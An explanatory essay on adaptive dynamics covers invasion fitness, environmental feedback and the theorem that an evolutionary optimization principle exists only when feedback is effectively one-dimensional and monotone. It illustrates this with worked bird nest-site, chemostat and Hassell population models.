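# When Evolution Maximizes Something: Environmental Feedback and the Existence of Optimization Principles

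## Why evolution need not maximize anything

Natural selection changes a population because some inherited characteristics lead to more surviving offspring than others. Biologists often describe the outcome as a maximum, saying for example that a bird lays the number of eggs that yields the most fledglings, or that a fish matures at the age that gives it the most descendants. The maximized quantity is called fitness, and predicting characteristics by finding its maximum is called optimization. Optimization is a standard method in life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies when organisms mature, how often they breed and how long they live.

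Evolution need not maximize anything, because a population changes the conditions under which its own members compete. It eats food, fills space, feeds predators and spreads disease, and a trait that does best under the old conditions may do badly under the new ones. Whether evolution maximizes something therefore depends on the ecology. From the mid-1990s onward, a group of mathematical biologists around Hans Metz and Odo Diekmann in the Netherlands worked out exactly when some quantity rises throughout evolution.

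### A population that crowds its own nest sites

*When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) describes a thought experiment in which birds need a nest site to breed and the number of sites is fixed. Each spring, the birds that survived the winter compete for sites at random. Those that get a site breed, and the rest disappear. Parents and young then have the same chance of surviving the next winter. The model leaves out genetics by treating the birds as if they cloned themselves.

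Suppose there are 100 sites, half of all birds survive the winter, and each breeding bird raises three young. In autumn there are 100 parents and 300 young, and half of these 400 birds live until spring. The 200 survivors compete for 100 sites, so each has an even chance of breeding. An average bird in spring therefore accounts for ½ × 4 × ½ = 1 bird the following spring, counting itself and its young, and the population holds steady.

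The trait here is the number of young. A trait (or strategy) is the inherited property, or list of properties, whose evolution a biologist wants to follow. The established type, with three young, is the resident, written X. A mutant, written Y, is a new type still too rare to affect anyone's conditions. The environment, written E, is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. For these birds, the part of the environment that matters is the crowd of 200. Metz and colleagues warn that intuition can mislead here. Nest sites limit the population in the mechanical sense, but their number is constant, while the density of competitors changes as the population evolves.

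A mutant that raises four young would account for ½ × 5 × ½ = 1.25 birds the following spring, so its numbers would grow by a quarter each year. Biologists call a rare mutant's long-run growth rate per head, in the environment the resident sets, its invasion fitness. If it is positive, the mutant can spread.

Growth of this kind cannot last, because a lineage that grew by a quarter every year would multiply almost five-billionfold in a century. As the new type spreads, more birds compete for sites each spring. Once it has replaced the old type, 250 birds compete, each bird's chance of a site has dropped to 40 percent, and the calculation becomes 0.4 × 5 × ½ = 1. The better breeders now only replace themselves, and any remaining birds of the old type decline by a fifth each year. In this loop, called environmental feedback, a population changes its environment, and the changed environment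 alters which types succeed.

The same reasoning applies beyond nest sites. An established population neither dies out nor grows without limit, so its long-run average growth rate per head must be zero, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* However well adapted a type is, its growth worsens its own conditions until it stops growing. This happens in different ways, and Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, mentions plants that shade one another, animals that deplete their food, and hosts that pass on infections. Argasinski and Broom's *The nest site lottery* (2013) gives another version of the bird story, in which adults keep their sites until they die and only newborns compete for the vacancies. If adults produce young at rate b and die at rate d, a newborn's chance of settling must end up at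 d/b. A more fertile type lowers that chance for every newborn, including its own.

Textbook population genetics tends to ignore this. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, observe that the usual introductory models give each genotype a constant fitness and track only the proportions of genes. In these models, taken literally, the population grows without limit or dies out unless its average fitness is exactly one.

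### The fixed landscape

The older practice of optimization treats each possible trait as a point on a map. The height of the ground at that point is the trait's fitness, and selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a summit. To make a prediction, a biologist picks a measurable stand-in for fitness, writes down the constraints (the combinations of traits that the organism's body can produce), and looks for the highest attainable point. According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, biologists have used bone strength and the rate of energy intake as stand-ins, and have justified the choice with a vague appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem, a 1930 result that ties the rate at which selection raises average fitness to the genetic variation in fitness. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann's undated lecture slides *When does evolution Optimise?* add three more stand-ins: r, the exponential growth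 rate of a population in a constant environment; R0, the average number of offspring in a lifetime; and the carrying capacity, the population size that a habitat can sustain.

Each stand-in for fitness rests on assumptions. Feeding rate, for example, is a poor measure of a forager's fitness if the best feeding grounds are full of predators. The deeper assumption is that the fitness landscape stays fixed while the population evolves. In a 2015 lecture, the ecologist Ulf Dieckmann called the picture of evolution as hill-climbing on a static landscape "attractively simple, but essentially wrong". The assumption is still common. *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes* (2026) notes that most theoretical frameworks treat the environment as externally given, slow to change, or independent of the population's composition.

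In the bird example, the fitness landscape shifts without changing which type does better. When the four-young type takes over, both types' yearly multiplication drops by a fifth, from 1.25 to 1 and from 1 to 0.8. Diekmann gives two informal examples in which the better choice depends on what is common. The first is driving, where nobody gains by driving on the right in Britain or on the left on the Continent. Each habit is unbeatable where it is common, though neither is better than the other. The second is the sex ratio. Since one male can father many young, a population of mostly daughters could grow faster than one with equal numbers. But every child has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and a mother who produces extra sons gains grandchildren. Her type spreads, and the ratio moves towards one half. Theorists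 call a trait that no alternative can invade, once it is common, an evolutionarily steady (or stable) strategy, or ESS. Both examples show that an ESS need not maximize anything.

The fixed landscape also left a puzzle about R0. In *Reproductive efficiencies in the evolution of life histories*, Charnov (2001) writes R0 as the product of two efficiencies: offspring survival per unit of resource invested in each offspring, and reproductive effort per unit of adult mortality. In his account, selection maximizes each efficiency. He also treats R0 as a property of the population, with a value of about 1 because crowding holds numbers steady. It is odd for a quantity to be at its maximum when something else has already fixed its value.

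The puzzle disappears once the environment enters the notation, because a type has no single R0. It has one for each environment. The birds again make this concrete (the figures count only young that live to their first spring):

| Lifetime offspring | A site for every bird | 200 birds for 100 sites | 250 birds for 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-young type | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Four-young type | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |

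Within any one column, all types face the same environment, and selection favours the type with the higher R0. This is the sense in which R0 is maximized. Each type has an R0 of exactly 1 at the level of crowding it creates as the resident.

In this table, the four-young type ranks first in every column, so a biologist could use any column and get the right answer. But if one type suffers more from crowding than another, the order can reverse between columns, and the answer then depends on which environment the biologist chose. Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, found that anthropologists were still maximizing R0 and justifying this only by zero population growth, which is not enough. Baldini grants that Charnov's own models often assume a form of crowding for which R0 is the right choice, although the articles that anthropologists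 cited did not mention this.

The method has a good record despite this gap, and Gyllenberg and colleagues explain why convincingly. An ESS maximizes invasion fitness in the environment that it creates. Conditions measured in the field already include the population's effect on its environment, so a biologist who computes the best trait for those conditions will often find the trait that the animals have. The method is much less useful for predicting what will evolve under a new fishing regime or a warmer climate, because the future environment must be predicted too.

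### Who asked when the practice holds

In *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, Mylius and Diekmann (1995) studied populations of a single type at a steady size and gave three conditions under which the ESS maximizes a fairly simple function. That function may be R0, r, or one of many other quantities, depending on the form of density dependence, that is, how crowding affects births, deaths and development. They used the best age at which to mature as their example and concluded that anyone studying such questions must specify how crowding limits growth.

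In their 1996 working paper, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann went further and asked for the exact conditions under which evolution maximizes any function at all. They did so partly because they had asked colleagues and found that few experimenters knew the limits of optimization, and that awareness was "rather dim even among most theorists". They suspected that researchers get more credit for positive predictions than for reminders about limitations. Their first remedy was to write the growth rate of a type Y as ρ(Y|E), which makes its dependence on the environment E explicit (the paper uses a comma instead of the bar). The journal version, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), added quick tests for whether evolution maximizes anything in a given model.

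In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*, Gyllenberg and Service (2011) then found conditions stated only in terms of which types can invade which, without reference to the environment. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service combined the two approaches in their 2011 chapter and applied them to seed germination and disease virulence. In 2016 Metz and Geritz proposed using the same conditions to define frequency-independent selection, a term ecologists had long used loosely for cases where types have a fixed order of competitive strength.

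The mathematics is settled, but its biological interpretation is still incomplete. According to the 1996 paper, mechanisms that met the conditions could be invented, but it was not known how wide a class of real mechanisms met them. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) described the result as a general theorem but still found its biological meaning unclear.

### What counts as an optimization principle

An optimization principle is a function of the traits, written ψ, whose maximum gives the evolutionary outcome under every constraint on the available traits. The definition covers every constraint because, as Gyllenberg and colleagues explain, a function that merely has its maximum at the ESS would be worthless. One can always construct such a function after finding the ESS by some other method, so it predicts nothing new.

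A useful ψ must be defined before anyone knows which traits the organism can produce, and it must give the right answer for any set of them. Biologists use optimization this way, deriving the quantity from the ecology and then exploring how the prediction changes with the constraints. Metz and colleagues' slides therefore treat an optimization principle as a property of a whole family of models, which combines one ecology with all possible constraints. A quantity that rises in one particular model need not be an optimization principle.

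Even the smallest interesting constraint, which leaves only two types, is a severe test of ψ. To pass it for every pair, ψ must be higher for Y than for X exactly when Y can invade X. In the bird model, the number of young passes because the largest brood size wins, whatever sizes are possible. If large broods also lowered the winter survival of parents and young alike, the number of young would fail, but the survival chance multiplied by one plus the number of young would pass.

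The sex ratio fails the test, even though a function that peaks at one half correctly identifies the ESS when every ratio is possible. Suppose that mothers can produce only 40 percent sons or 70 percent sons. Each type can invade when the other is common, because it produces more of the scarcer sex. A function ψ would therefore have to rank each type above the other, which is impossible. The driving example fails for the opposite reason, since neither habit can invade the other and ψ would have to rank each below the other.

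Metz, Mylius and Diekmann found that an optimization principle exists exactly when the environment's effect on which types can grow reduces to a single number, and a rise in that number never helps some types while harming others. When this condition fails, evolution may still arrive at a trait that no mutant can invade, but no fixed score of the traits will predict the outcome under every constraint.

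In the bird example, the single number is the size of the crowd, and a bigger crowd is bad for every type. In the sex-ratio case, the proportion of males also matters, and a higher proportion hurts mothers of sons but helps mothers of daughters. It is harder to say how often nature resembles the bird example. Metz and colleagues thought the condition "a rather special property" and suspected that optimization principles are so common in the literature because theorists, knowingly or not, build their models to have them. They offered this as a conviction and did not count either published models or natural populations.

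## Invasion fitness: success measured in an environment set by others

Whether an optimization principle exists depends on which types can grow in which environments, so applying this condition requires an exact measure of growth. In *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992) spelled out a measure that they thought mathematical biologists had already been using implicitly for a decade or two.

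Imagine a clone of type Y growing in an environment E that the clone itself cannot alter. If n(t) is the size of the clone at time t, its fitness in that environment is

ρ(Y|E) = the limit, as t grows, of (1/t) × ln[n(t)/n(0)].

The environment may change with the seasons, the weather or the numbers of other animals, as long as it has no lasting trend. Under broad conditions, a theorem then shows that the limit exists and does not depend on the ages or sizes of the founders.

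The logarithm matters when conditions vary. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and a clone doubles in good years and shrinks to 40 percent of its size in bad ones. Over two years it multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it is dying out, and ρ = ln(0.8)/2 ≈ −0.11 per year. The arithmetic mean of the yearly factors is 1.2, which would wrongly suggest growth.

### The resident sets the conditions

A resident population, left alone, settles into some lasting pattern, which mathematicians call an attractor. It may be a steady size, a regular cycle or chaotic fluctuation. Eattr(X) denotes the environment that resident X produces once it has settled. The invasion fitness of a mutant Y is its growth rate there:

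s(Y|X) = ρ(Y|Eattr(X)).

Among the birds that raise three young, the mutants that raise four multiply by 1.25 a year, so their invasion fitness is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. In general, if residents raise M(X) young and mutants raise M(Y), the mutants' invasion fitness is s(Y|X) = ln[(1 + M(Y))/(1 + M(X))].

If Y and X are the same, this formula gives ln 1 = 0. The same result, s(X|X) = 0, holds in every model of this kind, because an established population neither dies out nor grows without limit. The argument is about a long-run average, so it also covers populations that cycle or fluctuate chaotically. Invasion fitness therefore does not accumulate, and the four-young type's value of 0.22 falls to zero once that type has taken over.

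The zero is also useful in calculations. Metz, in the lecture slides *How should we define fitness for general ecological scenarios?*, treats a population that multiplies each year by a × f^b. Here a is reproduction without crowding, f is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding increases, and b is the type's sensitivity to crowding. Writing φ for the long-run average of ln f, the growth rate is ln a + bφ. Since this must be zero for the resident, φ = −ln a(X)/b(X), and therefore

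s(Y|X) = ln a(Y) − b(Y) × ln a(X)/b(X).

Such populations can fluctuate chaotically, but we can work out which mutants can invade without simulating them. For example, if a resident has a = 4 and b = 1, a mutant with a = 6 and b = 1.5 reproduces faster in an empty habitat, but its invasion fitness is about −0.29, so it cannot invade.

### What the definition assumes

The mutant must be too rare to affect its own conditions. This requires a large, well-mixed population, in which many others each influence an individual only slightly. If a mutant spends its life among the same few neighbours, some of them may also be mutants, however rare the mutation is in the whole population. Metz and colleagues noted in 1996 that theorists can sometimes handle such cases with inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives.

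Mutations must also be rare, so that the resident population has settled before the next mutant appears. This separation between fast ecology and slow evolution lets a theorist equate a mutant's fitness with its initial growth rate in the resident's environment, as Metz (2011) explains in *Thoughts on the geometry of meso-evolution*. The basic theory also assumes that individuals clone themselves. Sex, large mutations and small populations complicate the theory.

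Even under these assumptions, a mutant with positive invasion fitness may fail to invade, because a single founder can die by accident. For a small advantage in a constant environment, Metz's slides give the probability of success as about 2 ln R0/σ², where σ² is the variance in lifetime offspring number between individuals. With R0 = 1.05 and a variance of 1, the probability is roughly one in ten. A mutant whose fitness is zero or negative eventually disappears.

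The outcome of a successful invasion depends on the reverse test, s(X|Y), which measures whether the resident X could invade a population of the mutant Y. According to Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, the mutant replaces the resident if s(Y|X) is positive and s(X|Y) is negative, because the resident cannot recover once it is rare. If both are positive, neither type can eliminate the other.

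### The contrast with textbook fitness

In the simplest textbook model of selection, each genotype has a fixed relative chance of surviving to breed. The selection coefficient of a new gene variant is the logarithm of its carriers' survival minus the logarithm of the residents' survival, and it equals the rate at which the variant's share of the population first grows. In 1992, Metz and colleagues extended this coefficient to populations with overlapping generations, differences in age or size, and changing conditions. The resulting measure, invasion fitness, depends on both the mutant and the resident whose environment it enters, rather than on a single genotype as in the textbook model.

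The two agree in a special case that Metz and Geritz describe, in which crowding multiplies every genotype's fitness by the same factor. The factor then cancels when one compares genotypes. The bird model has this form, since every bird has the same chance of a nest site, so only the brood sizes appear in the formula for s(Y|X). The model with a and b does not, because crowding hurts types with a high b more. Metz (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Fitness*, relates the two concepts to different kinds of research. Population geneticists follow short-term changes in the proportions of types under a simplified ecology, whereas evolutionary ecologists study long-term evolution by repeated invasion, often under a complicated ecology.

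### Why the sign is enough

In this notation, a type X* is an ESS if s(Y|X*) is negative for every alternative Y. Checking this requires only the sign of invasion fitness, so any quantity with the same sign, called a fitness proxy, can replace it. The best-known fitness proxy is ln R0, the logarithm of the average lifetime number of offspring.

In a constant environment, ρ is the ordinary exponential growth rate r, and its link with R0 follows from a classical equation of demography. Let Λ(a) be the expected rate at which an individual produces offspring at age a, allowing for the chance that it has died by then. The growth rate r is the number that solves

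∫ e^(−ra) Λ(a) da = 1.

When r = 0, the left side is the total expected offspring, R0. Raising r makes the left side smaller, so for it to equal 1, r must be positive if R0 is above 1 and negative if R0 is below 1. So r and ln R0 have the same sign. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that this also holds for organisms that can start life in different states, such as at different sizes or in different places.

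The two measures can rank types differently. A type that has two offspring at age one and then dies has r = ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. A type that has three offspring at age two has a higher R0 but a lower r, about 0.55 per year. Both measures correctly show that both types can grow, but R0 does not account for how soon the offspring arrive. For small mutational steps, r is close to ln R0 divided by the average age at which parents give birth.

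In the environment that an ESS creates, r and R0 no longer disagree about which strategy is best. The ESS has r = 0 and R0 = 1 there, while every alternative has r below 0 and R0 below 1. In any other environment the choice between r and R0 can matter, and that choice depends on how crowding acts.

### Finding an ESS

In their 1996 paper, Metz and colleagues define the search for an ESS in four steps. A model from Diekmann's guide is simple enough to go through by hand. Microbes live in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh food flows while fluid and microbes flow out at the same rate D. The whole environment is one number, the food concentration S. The trait Y is the efficiency with which a microbe turns food into new microbes, and a more efficient microbe takes longer to process each unit of food. Diekmann does not give a formula for this trade-off. If the processing time is Y²,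 and suitable units make the other constants equal to 1, the growth rate is

ρ(Y|S) = YS/(1 + Y²S) − D, with D = 1 to begin with.

The first step is to find the best type for each environment, which calculus gives here as Y = 1/√S. Plentiful food favours microbes that process it fast, and scarce food favours those that convert it efficiently.

Setting a type's growth rate to zero gives the environment it creates as a resident, which is a food concentration of S = 1/[X(1 − X)]. For example, a resident with efficiency X = 0.2 leaves a food concentration of 6.25.

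The third step is to look for a type that is the best reply to its own environment. An efficiency of 0.2 does not qualify, because it leaves a concentration of 6.25, where 0.4 does best. An efficiency of 0.4 lowers the concentration to 4.17, where 0.49 does best, so it does not qualify either. Only 0.5 qualifies, because it leaves a concentration of 4, where 0.5 does best.

The last step is to check that a series of successful mutants can lead to this type from a reasonable range of starting points. Geritz and colleagues stress that being unbeatable and being attainable are independent properties, and an unbeatable type is of little use as a prediction if populations evolve away from it.

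These steps take a lot of work in realistic models. Metz and colleagues remarked that the full procedure "has a habit of exceeding the available computer capacity". Having a function of the traits to maximize instead would save much of this work, which is a practical reason to ask when one exists.

### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

When the trait is a single number, a chart can replace much of the algebra. A pairwise invasibility plot has the resident's trait on the horizontal axis and the mutant's on the vertical axis, and marks each point with the sign of s(Y|X). For the chemostat, a mutant can invade exactly when Y(1 − Y) is larger than X(1 − X). A coarse version of the plot looks like this:

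| Mutant ↓ / Resident → | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0 | − | − | − | − | − | 0 |
| **0.7** | + | 0 | − | − | − | 0 | + |
| **0.6** | + | + | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| **0.5** | + | + | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| **0.4** | + | + | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| **0.3** | + | 0 | − | − | − | 0 | + |
| **0.2** | 0 | − | − | − | − | − | 0 |

The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains only zeros, because the mutant there is identical to the resident. The other line of zeros marks pairs of different types that leave the same amount of food.

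A plus in a resident's column marks a mutant that can invade. In this model the invader takes over, so we can follow evolution by moving sideways from the plus to the diagonal, which leads to the new resident's column, and repeating the process there. Diekmann compares this to climbing stairs. A population might go from 0.2 to 0.7, then to 0.4, then to 0.5. The column for 0.5 has a minus everywhere except at 0.5 itself, so evolution stops there.

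Each column is a fitness landscape, and each successful invasion moves the population to a different column. A mutant with efficiency 0.7 can invade a resident with efficiency 0.2 but not one with efficiency 0.4.

If mutations are small, only the strip next to the diagonal matters. A plus just above the diagonal means slightly larger trait values can invade, and a plus just below means slightly smaller ones can. The corresponding quantity is the selection gradient G(X), the slope of s(Y|X) with respect to Y at Y = X. A trait value where G is zero is called a singular strategy. In the plot, it lies where another line of zeros crosses the diagonal, here at 0.5.

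A singular strategy resists nearby mutants if its column has minuses directly above and below the diagonal, that is, if ∂²s/∂Y² is negative there. It attracts populations if the pluses lie above the diagonal on its left and below the diagonal on its right, so that G changes from positive to negative. The strategy at 0.5 has both properties, but all four combinations are possible. Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, expect strategies that resist invasion without attracting populations to be rare in nature, since evolution from any nearby value leads away from them. If a strategy attracts populations but does not resist invasion, mutants on both sides can invade a population that has approached it, and the population may split in two.

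Metz's slides give a numerical method for models that cannot be solved algebraically. One picks a resident, simulates it until it settles, and computes the growth rates of mutants in the resulting environment. One then repeats this for other residents, tracing the lines where the mutants' growth rates change sign.

### Why optimization studies often succeed

The chemostat example shows numerically why optimization works under measured conditions and fails under changed ones. Suppose a biologist who knows nothing about feedback measures a food concentration of 4 in the vessel and calculates which efficiency gives the fastest growth at that concentration. The answer is 0.5, which is the efficiency the microbes have. This calculation is only the first step of the ESS procedure, but it gives the right answer because the microbes, already at the ESS, have set the food concentration that the biologist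 measured.

This works only if evolution has already reached the ESS. In a vessel whose residents still have an efficiency of 0.2, the same biologist would measure a concentration of 6.25 and calculate an optimum of 0.4. That type could invade, but it is not the ESS. The biologist must also measure S in the population's own surroundings, since S is different in a laboratory dish with ample food.

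Now suppose the flow through the vessel slows by a fifth, so that D falls from 1 to 0.8. Fewer microbes wash out, so their numbers build up and reduce the food concentration from 4 to about 2.67 before any new mutant appears. More efficient types can then invade, and evolution stops at an efficiency of 0.625 and a food concentration of 2.56. A biologist who kept using the old concentration of 4 would predict no evolution, because the best reply to a given food concentration, 1/√S, does not depend on D.

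Gyllenberg and colleagues consider the optimization literature imprecise rather than wrong. They say its results hold in fewer cases than their users suggest, and that biologists have tested them only in those cases. A test at the original flow rate would have confirmed the biologist's method without revealing that it fails when the flow changes.

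## The theorem: one environmental number with a monotone effect

To predict evolution under a changed flow rate or a new fishing regime, a biologist needs a score that ranks traits correctly in whatever environment the population creates. Metz and colleagues proved that such a score exists if and only if one condition holds, which they stated both in terms of traits and in terms of environments.

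In its trait form, the condition requires that a type's traits X, however many there are, combine into one number ψ(X), and that a higher ψ never turns growth into decline. In symbols, there must be a function α that increases with ψ such that

sign ρ(X|E) = sign α(ψ(X), E),

where "sign" records only whether a quantity is positive, zero or negative.

In its environment form, the condition requires that all features of the environment combine into one number φ(E), a measure of how good conditions are, and that better conditions never turn any type's growth into decline. There must then be a function β that increases with φ such that

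sign ρ(X|E) = sign β(X, φ(E)).

These equations need to hold only in environments that some resident population can create.

The trait form is a careful version of a common justification for optimization, namely that a more efficient organism does better in any relevant environment. Metz and colleagues remark that biologists rarely mention the phrase "in any relevant environment", although the argument depends on it. The environment form looks like a different claim, but the two are equivalent. Whenever they hold, one can choose ψ and φ so that

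sign ρ(X|E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

Evolution then maximizes ψ and pushes φ as low as the available traits allow, so ψ is an optimization principle. Metz and colleagues use the term "pessimization principle" for a function of the environment that evolution minimizes under every constraint.

### The sum in the nest-site model

The nest-site model illustrates the sum. With 100 sites and a winter survival of one half, a type that raises M young grows by a factor of 50 × (1 + M)/n each year, where n is the number of birds competing in spring. Its numbers stay constant when M = n/50 − 1, which is three young among 200 competitors and four among 250.

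Now let ψ be the brood size M, and let φ be minus the break-even brood, 1 − n/50. Their sum is the number of young a type raises beyond what it needs to hold steady:

| | 200 birds compete (φ = −3) | 250 birds compete (φ = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Three young (ψ = 3) | 0: holds steady | −1: shrinks by a fifth a year |
| Four young (ψ = 4) | +1: grows by a quarter a year | 0: holds steady |

When the four-young type takes over, the population moves from the left column to the right, so ψ rises from 3 to 4 and φ falls from −3 to −4. The sum gives the direction of each change but not its speed.

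Other choices of ψ and φ also work, provided they match. For example, the quality of the environment can be measured by 1/n, which is higher when fewer birds compete. The matching ψ is then −1/[50(1 + M)], which equals −1/200 for the three-young type and −1/250 for the four-young type, so it ranks them in the same order. Adding 1/n to the plain brood size would not work, because the sum is always positive and would wrongly imply that every type grows in every environment. Metz and colleagues warn about this mistake and prove that any two optimization principles for the same model must rank all types identically.

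### Why the two forms are equivalent

The lecture notes *Derivation of the “ecological” necessary and sufficient conditions* prove the theorem in a few short steps, using the fact that a resident has zero growth in the environment it creates, Eattr(X).

Suppose the environment form holds. Because resident X has zero growth at home, β(X, φ(Eattr(X))) = 0. Because β increases with φ, type X grows wherever φ is higher than at home and declines wherever φ is lower. Therefore

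sign ρ(X|E) = sign[φ(E) − φ(Eattr(X))].

If we define ψ(X) = −φ(Eattr(X)), the right-hand side becomes ψ(X) + φ(E). A type's score is therefore the negative of the quality of the environment it produces, so the best type is the one whose population can hold steady in the worst conditions.

Suppose instead the trait form holds. Every relevant environment has some resident with zero growth, and that resident's ψ is the break-even score there. Define φ(E) as minus this score, so that α(−φ(E), E) = 0. Since α increases with ψ, a type grows in E exactly when its score exceeds −φ(E), that is, when ψ(X) + φ(E) is positive. The nest-site calculation used this argument, with brood size as the score.

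Both forms therefore lead to the sum. The sum in turn implies both forms, because it increases with ψ and with φ.

In the environment of resident X, φ equals −ψ(X), so the sum for a mutant Y is ψ(Y) − ψ(X), and Y's invasion fitness has the same sign. A mutant can therefore invade exactly when its ψ is higher than the resident's. Whatever constraint limits the available types, the type that no other can invade is the one with the highest ψ.

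The less obvious half of the theorem is the converse: if any optimization principle exists, the model must have this structure. Here the constraints that allow just two types do the work. As the sex-ratio and driving examples showed, an optimization principle ψ must rank one type above another exactly when the first can invade the second. A tie must mean that each has zero growth in the other's environment. In short,

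sign ρ(X₁|Eattr(X₂)) = sign[ψ(X₁) − ψ(X₂)].

Since this holds for every pair, one can label each resident's environment with φ(Eattr(X)) = −ψ(X), which gives the sum again. The labels are consistent because two types that create the same environment both have zero growth in it and so have the same ψ. Metz and colleagues extend the argument to environments that several coexisting types create together. The same reasoning produces a matching ψ when it starts from a pessimization principle.

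Requiring only that ψ give the right answer for every pair of types therefore places a strong restriction on the ecology. All the environments that residents can create must rank from best to worst in the same order for every type.

### One-dimensional, monotone, effectively

In their 1996 working paper, Metz and colleagues called the condition "one-dimensional" action, although their formulas required more. The journal version added the words "monotone" and "effectively", and Metz and Geritz later defined the three properties separately.

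The effective dimension of the feedback is the number of environmental variables that independently influence the sign of invasion fitness, that is, whether a type grows or declines. It is the length of the shortest list of environmental measures that determines this sign for every type in every relevant environment. The feedback is one-dimensional if a single measure is enough.

This can be fewer than the variables in the model. Gyllenberg and colleagues give the example of a perennial plant that sheds seeds in both autumn and spring. Autumn seeds must survive the winter, with chance u, and then the seedling stage, with chance v, and crowding affects both chances. Spring seeds germinate in the same year and escape both hazards. The evolving traits are the numbers of seeds a plant sheds in each season. A type can grow when

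u × v × A > B,

where A measures its output through autumn seeds, and B is the part of its own replacement that adult survival and spring seeds leave uncovered. The model has two environmental variables, but only their product matters, so the effective dimension is one. Evolution maximizes A/B.

If crowding also killed spring seeds, their separate survival chance w would matter as well as the product uv. A low uv would most hurt plants that relied on autumn seeds, and a low w those that relied on spring seeds. The effective dimension would be two, unless uv and w always rose and fell together, for instance because both depended only on the total number of plants.

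Feedback through a single environmental variable may not be monotone, because the same change can help one type and hurt another. For example, suppose two plants both make the soil more acid as they spread. Plant A grows only when an acidity index is between 1 and 3, and plant B only when it is between 4 and 6. A stand of A raises the index to 3 and stops spreading there, while a stand of B raises it to 6. B can establish itself only where enough plants arrive together to acidify the soil. The feedback is one-dimensional because acidity alone decides which plant grows, but a rise from 2 to 5 hurts A and helps B. Soil at 3 is too mild for B, and soil at 6 is too acid for A. There is no optimization principle, because whichever plant is established keeps the other out.

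According to Metz and Geritz, a single variable without a monotone effect also allows cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where each of three types can invade one of the others in turn. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) likewise require an optimization model to have a single feedback variable and a growth rate that is uniformly monotone in that variable.

The word "effectively" relaxes the condition, which has to hold only for the sign of the growth rate, not its size. Metz and Geritz point out that an environment may act one-dimensionally on the growth rate ρ but not on ln R0, or the reverse. Both have the same sign, so the effective dimension does not depend on which one a biologist uses to measure success.

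A harder version of the nest-site model shows how much the word "effectively" can cover. Metz and colleagues let the birds that fail to get a site survive as non-breeders, and let winter survival p vary from year to year. The growth rate becomes

ρ = average of ln p + average of ln(1 + 100M/n),

where both averages run over many years. The environment is now an endless record of winters and crowds, which no one would call a single number at first sight. Yet a larger brood raises the second term in every year, whatever the crowd, so M is still an optimization principle. By the theorem, a matching φ must exist. It is minus the brood size at which the two averages cancel.

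This φ has no simple formula. Finding it requires simulating the population and recording how often each crowd size occurs. The theorem therefore guarantees that environments can be ranked, but it doesn't always provide a practical way to rank them. Metz and colleagues note that in most models, at most one of the two functions in the sum has an explicit formula, and that the trait form or the environment form is easier to recognize than the sum.

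### A faster grower that loses

In the nest-site model the better type is also the more fertile one, so one could guess the optimization principle without a theorem. The principle is less obvious in the model where types differ in their reproduction without crowding, a, and their sensitivity to crowding, b. Hassell, Lawton and May popularized a version of it in 1976. If n is this year's population and n′ next year's,

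n′ = a·n/(1 + cn)^b.

Here c is the crowding each individual causes. When several types live together, they all experience the same total crowding C, the sum of cn over the types.

The growth rate is again ln a + bφ(E), where φ(E) is now minus the average of ln(1 + C). Taking b outside the brackets gives

ρ(X|E) = b × [ln(a)/b + φ(E)].

Since b is positive, the sign depends only on the expression in brackets, which is already the sum of a trait score and an environmental score. Evolution therefore maximizes the trait score, ψ = ln(a)/b.

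Consider a type with a = 10 and b = 2, and another with a = 20 and b = 3. Their scores are ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15 and ln(20)/3 ≈ 1.00, so the first type should win, even though the second grows twice as fast in an empty world. The yearly multiplication of each type at different levels of crowding confirms this:

| Crowding, 1 + C | a = 10, b = 2 | a = 20, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (empty world) | 10 | 20 |
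| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.71 (set by a = 20, b = 3) | 1.36 | 1 |
| 3.16 (set by a = 10, b = 2) | 1 | 0.63 |

The slower grower increases by 36 percent a year in the environment its rival creates. Once it has taken over, the rival would shrink by 37 percent a year. A biologist who measured both types in uncrowded laboratory conditions would have wrongly predicted that the faster grower would win.

The table also shows why the theorem needs the word "effectively". The order of the two types' growth rates reverses when 1 + C equals 2, so no score computed from the traits alone could rank their growth rates in every environment. But both types are still growing at that point. When their growth rates have opposite signs, the type with the higher ψ is always the one that grows.

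ψ does not depend on the parameter c. A type that causes twice as much crowding per head as another type with the same a and b reaches only half the population size, but neither has an advantage over the other, because both experience the same total crowding. Evolution here maximizes the crowding a type can bear, not the number of individuals.

The principle makes constraints easy to explore. If organisms can raise a only by becoming more sensitive to crowding, we can plot the possible combinations of a and b and find the one with the highest ln(a)/b. When Gyllenberg and colleagues did this with a plausible trade-off, the winning type generally had a stable population size, so evolution in this model tends to lead away from chaos.

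### Rare in nature, common in textbooks

In these examples, details that could have invalidated the principle drop out of the calculation. In the Hassell model, crowding may fluctuate, but only the average of ln(1 + C) matters, because every type's logarithmic growth is a linear function of ln(1 + C). There is no reason to expect most organisms to respond this way. Kisdi and Geritz note that fluctuations may raise the dimension of the feedback. Metz and colleagues give the example of a single food resource. A steady food level can be described by one number, but a fluctuating one has a whole history, and two types may respond differently to its peaks and troughs.

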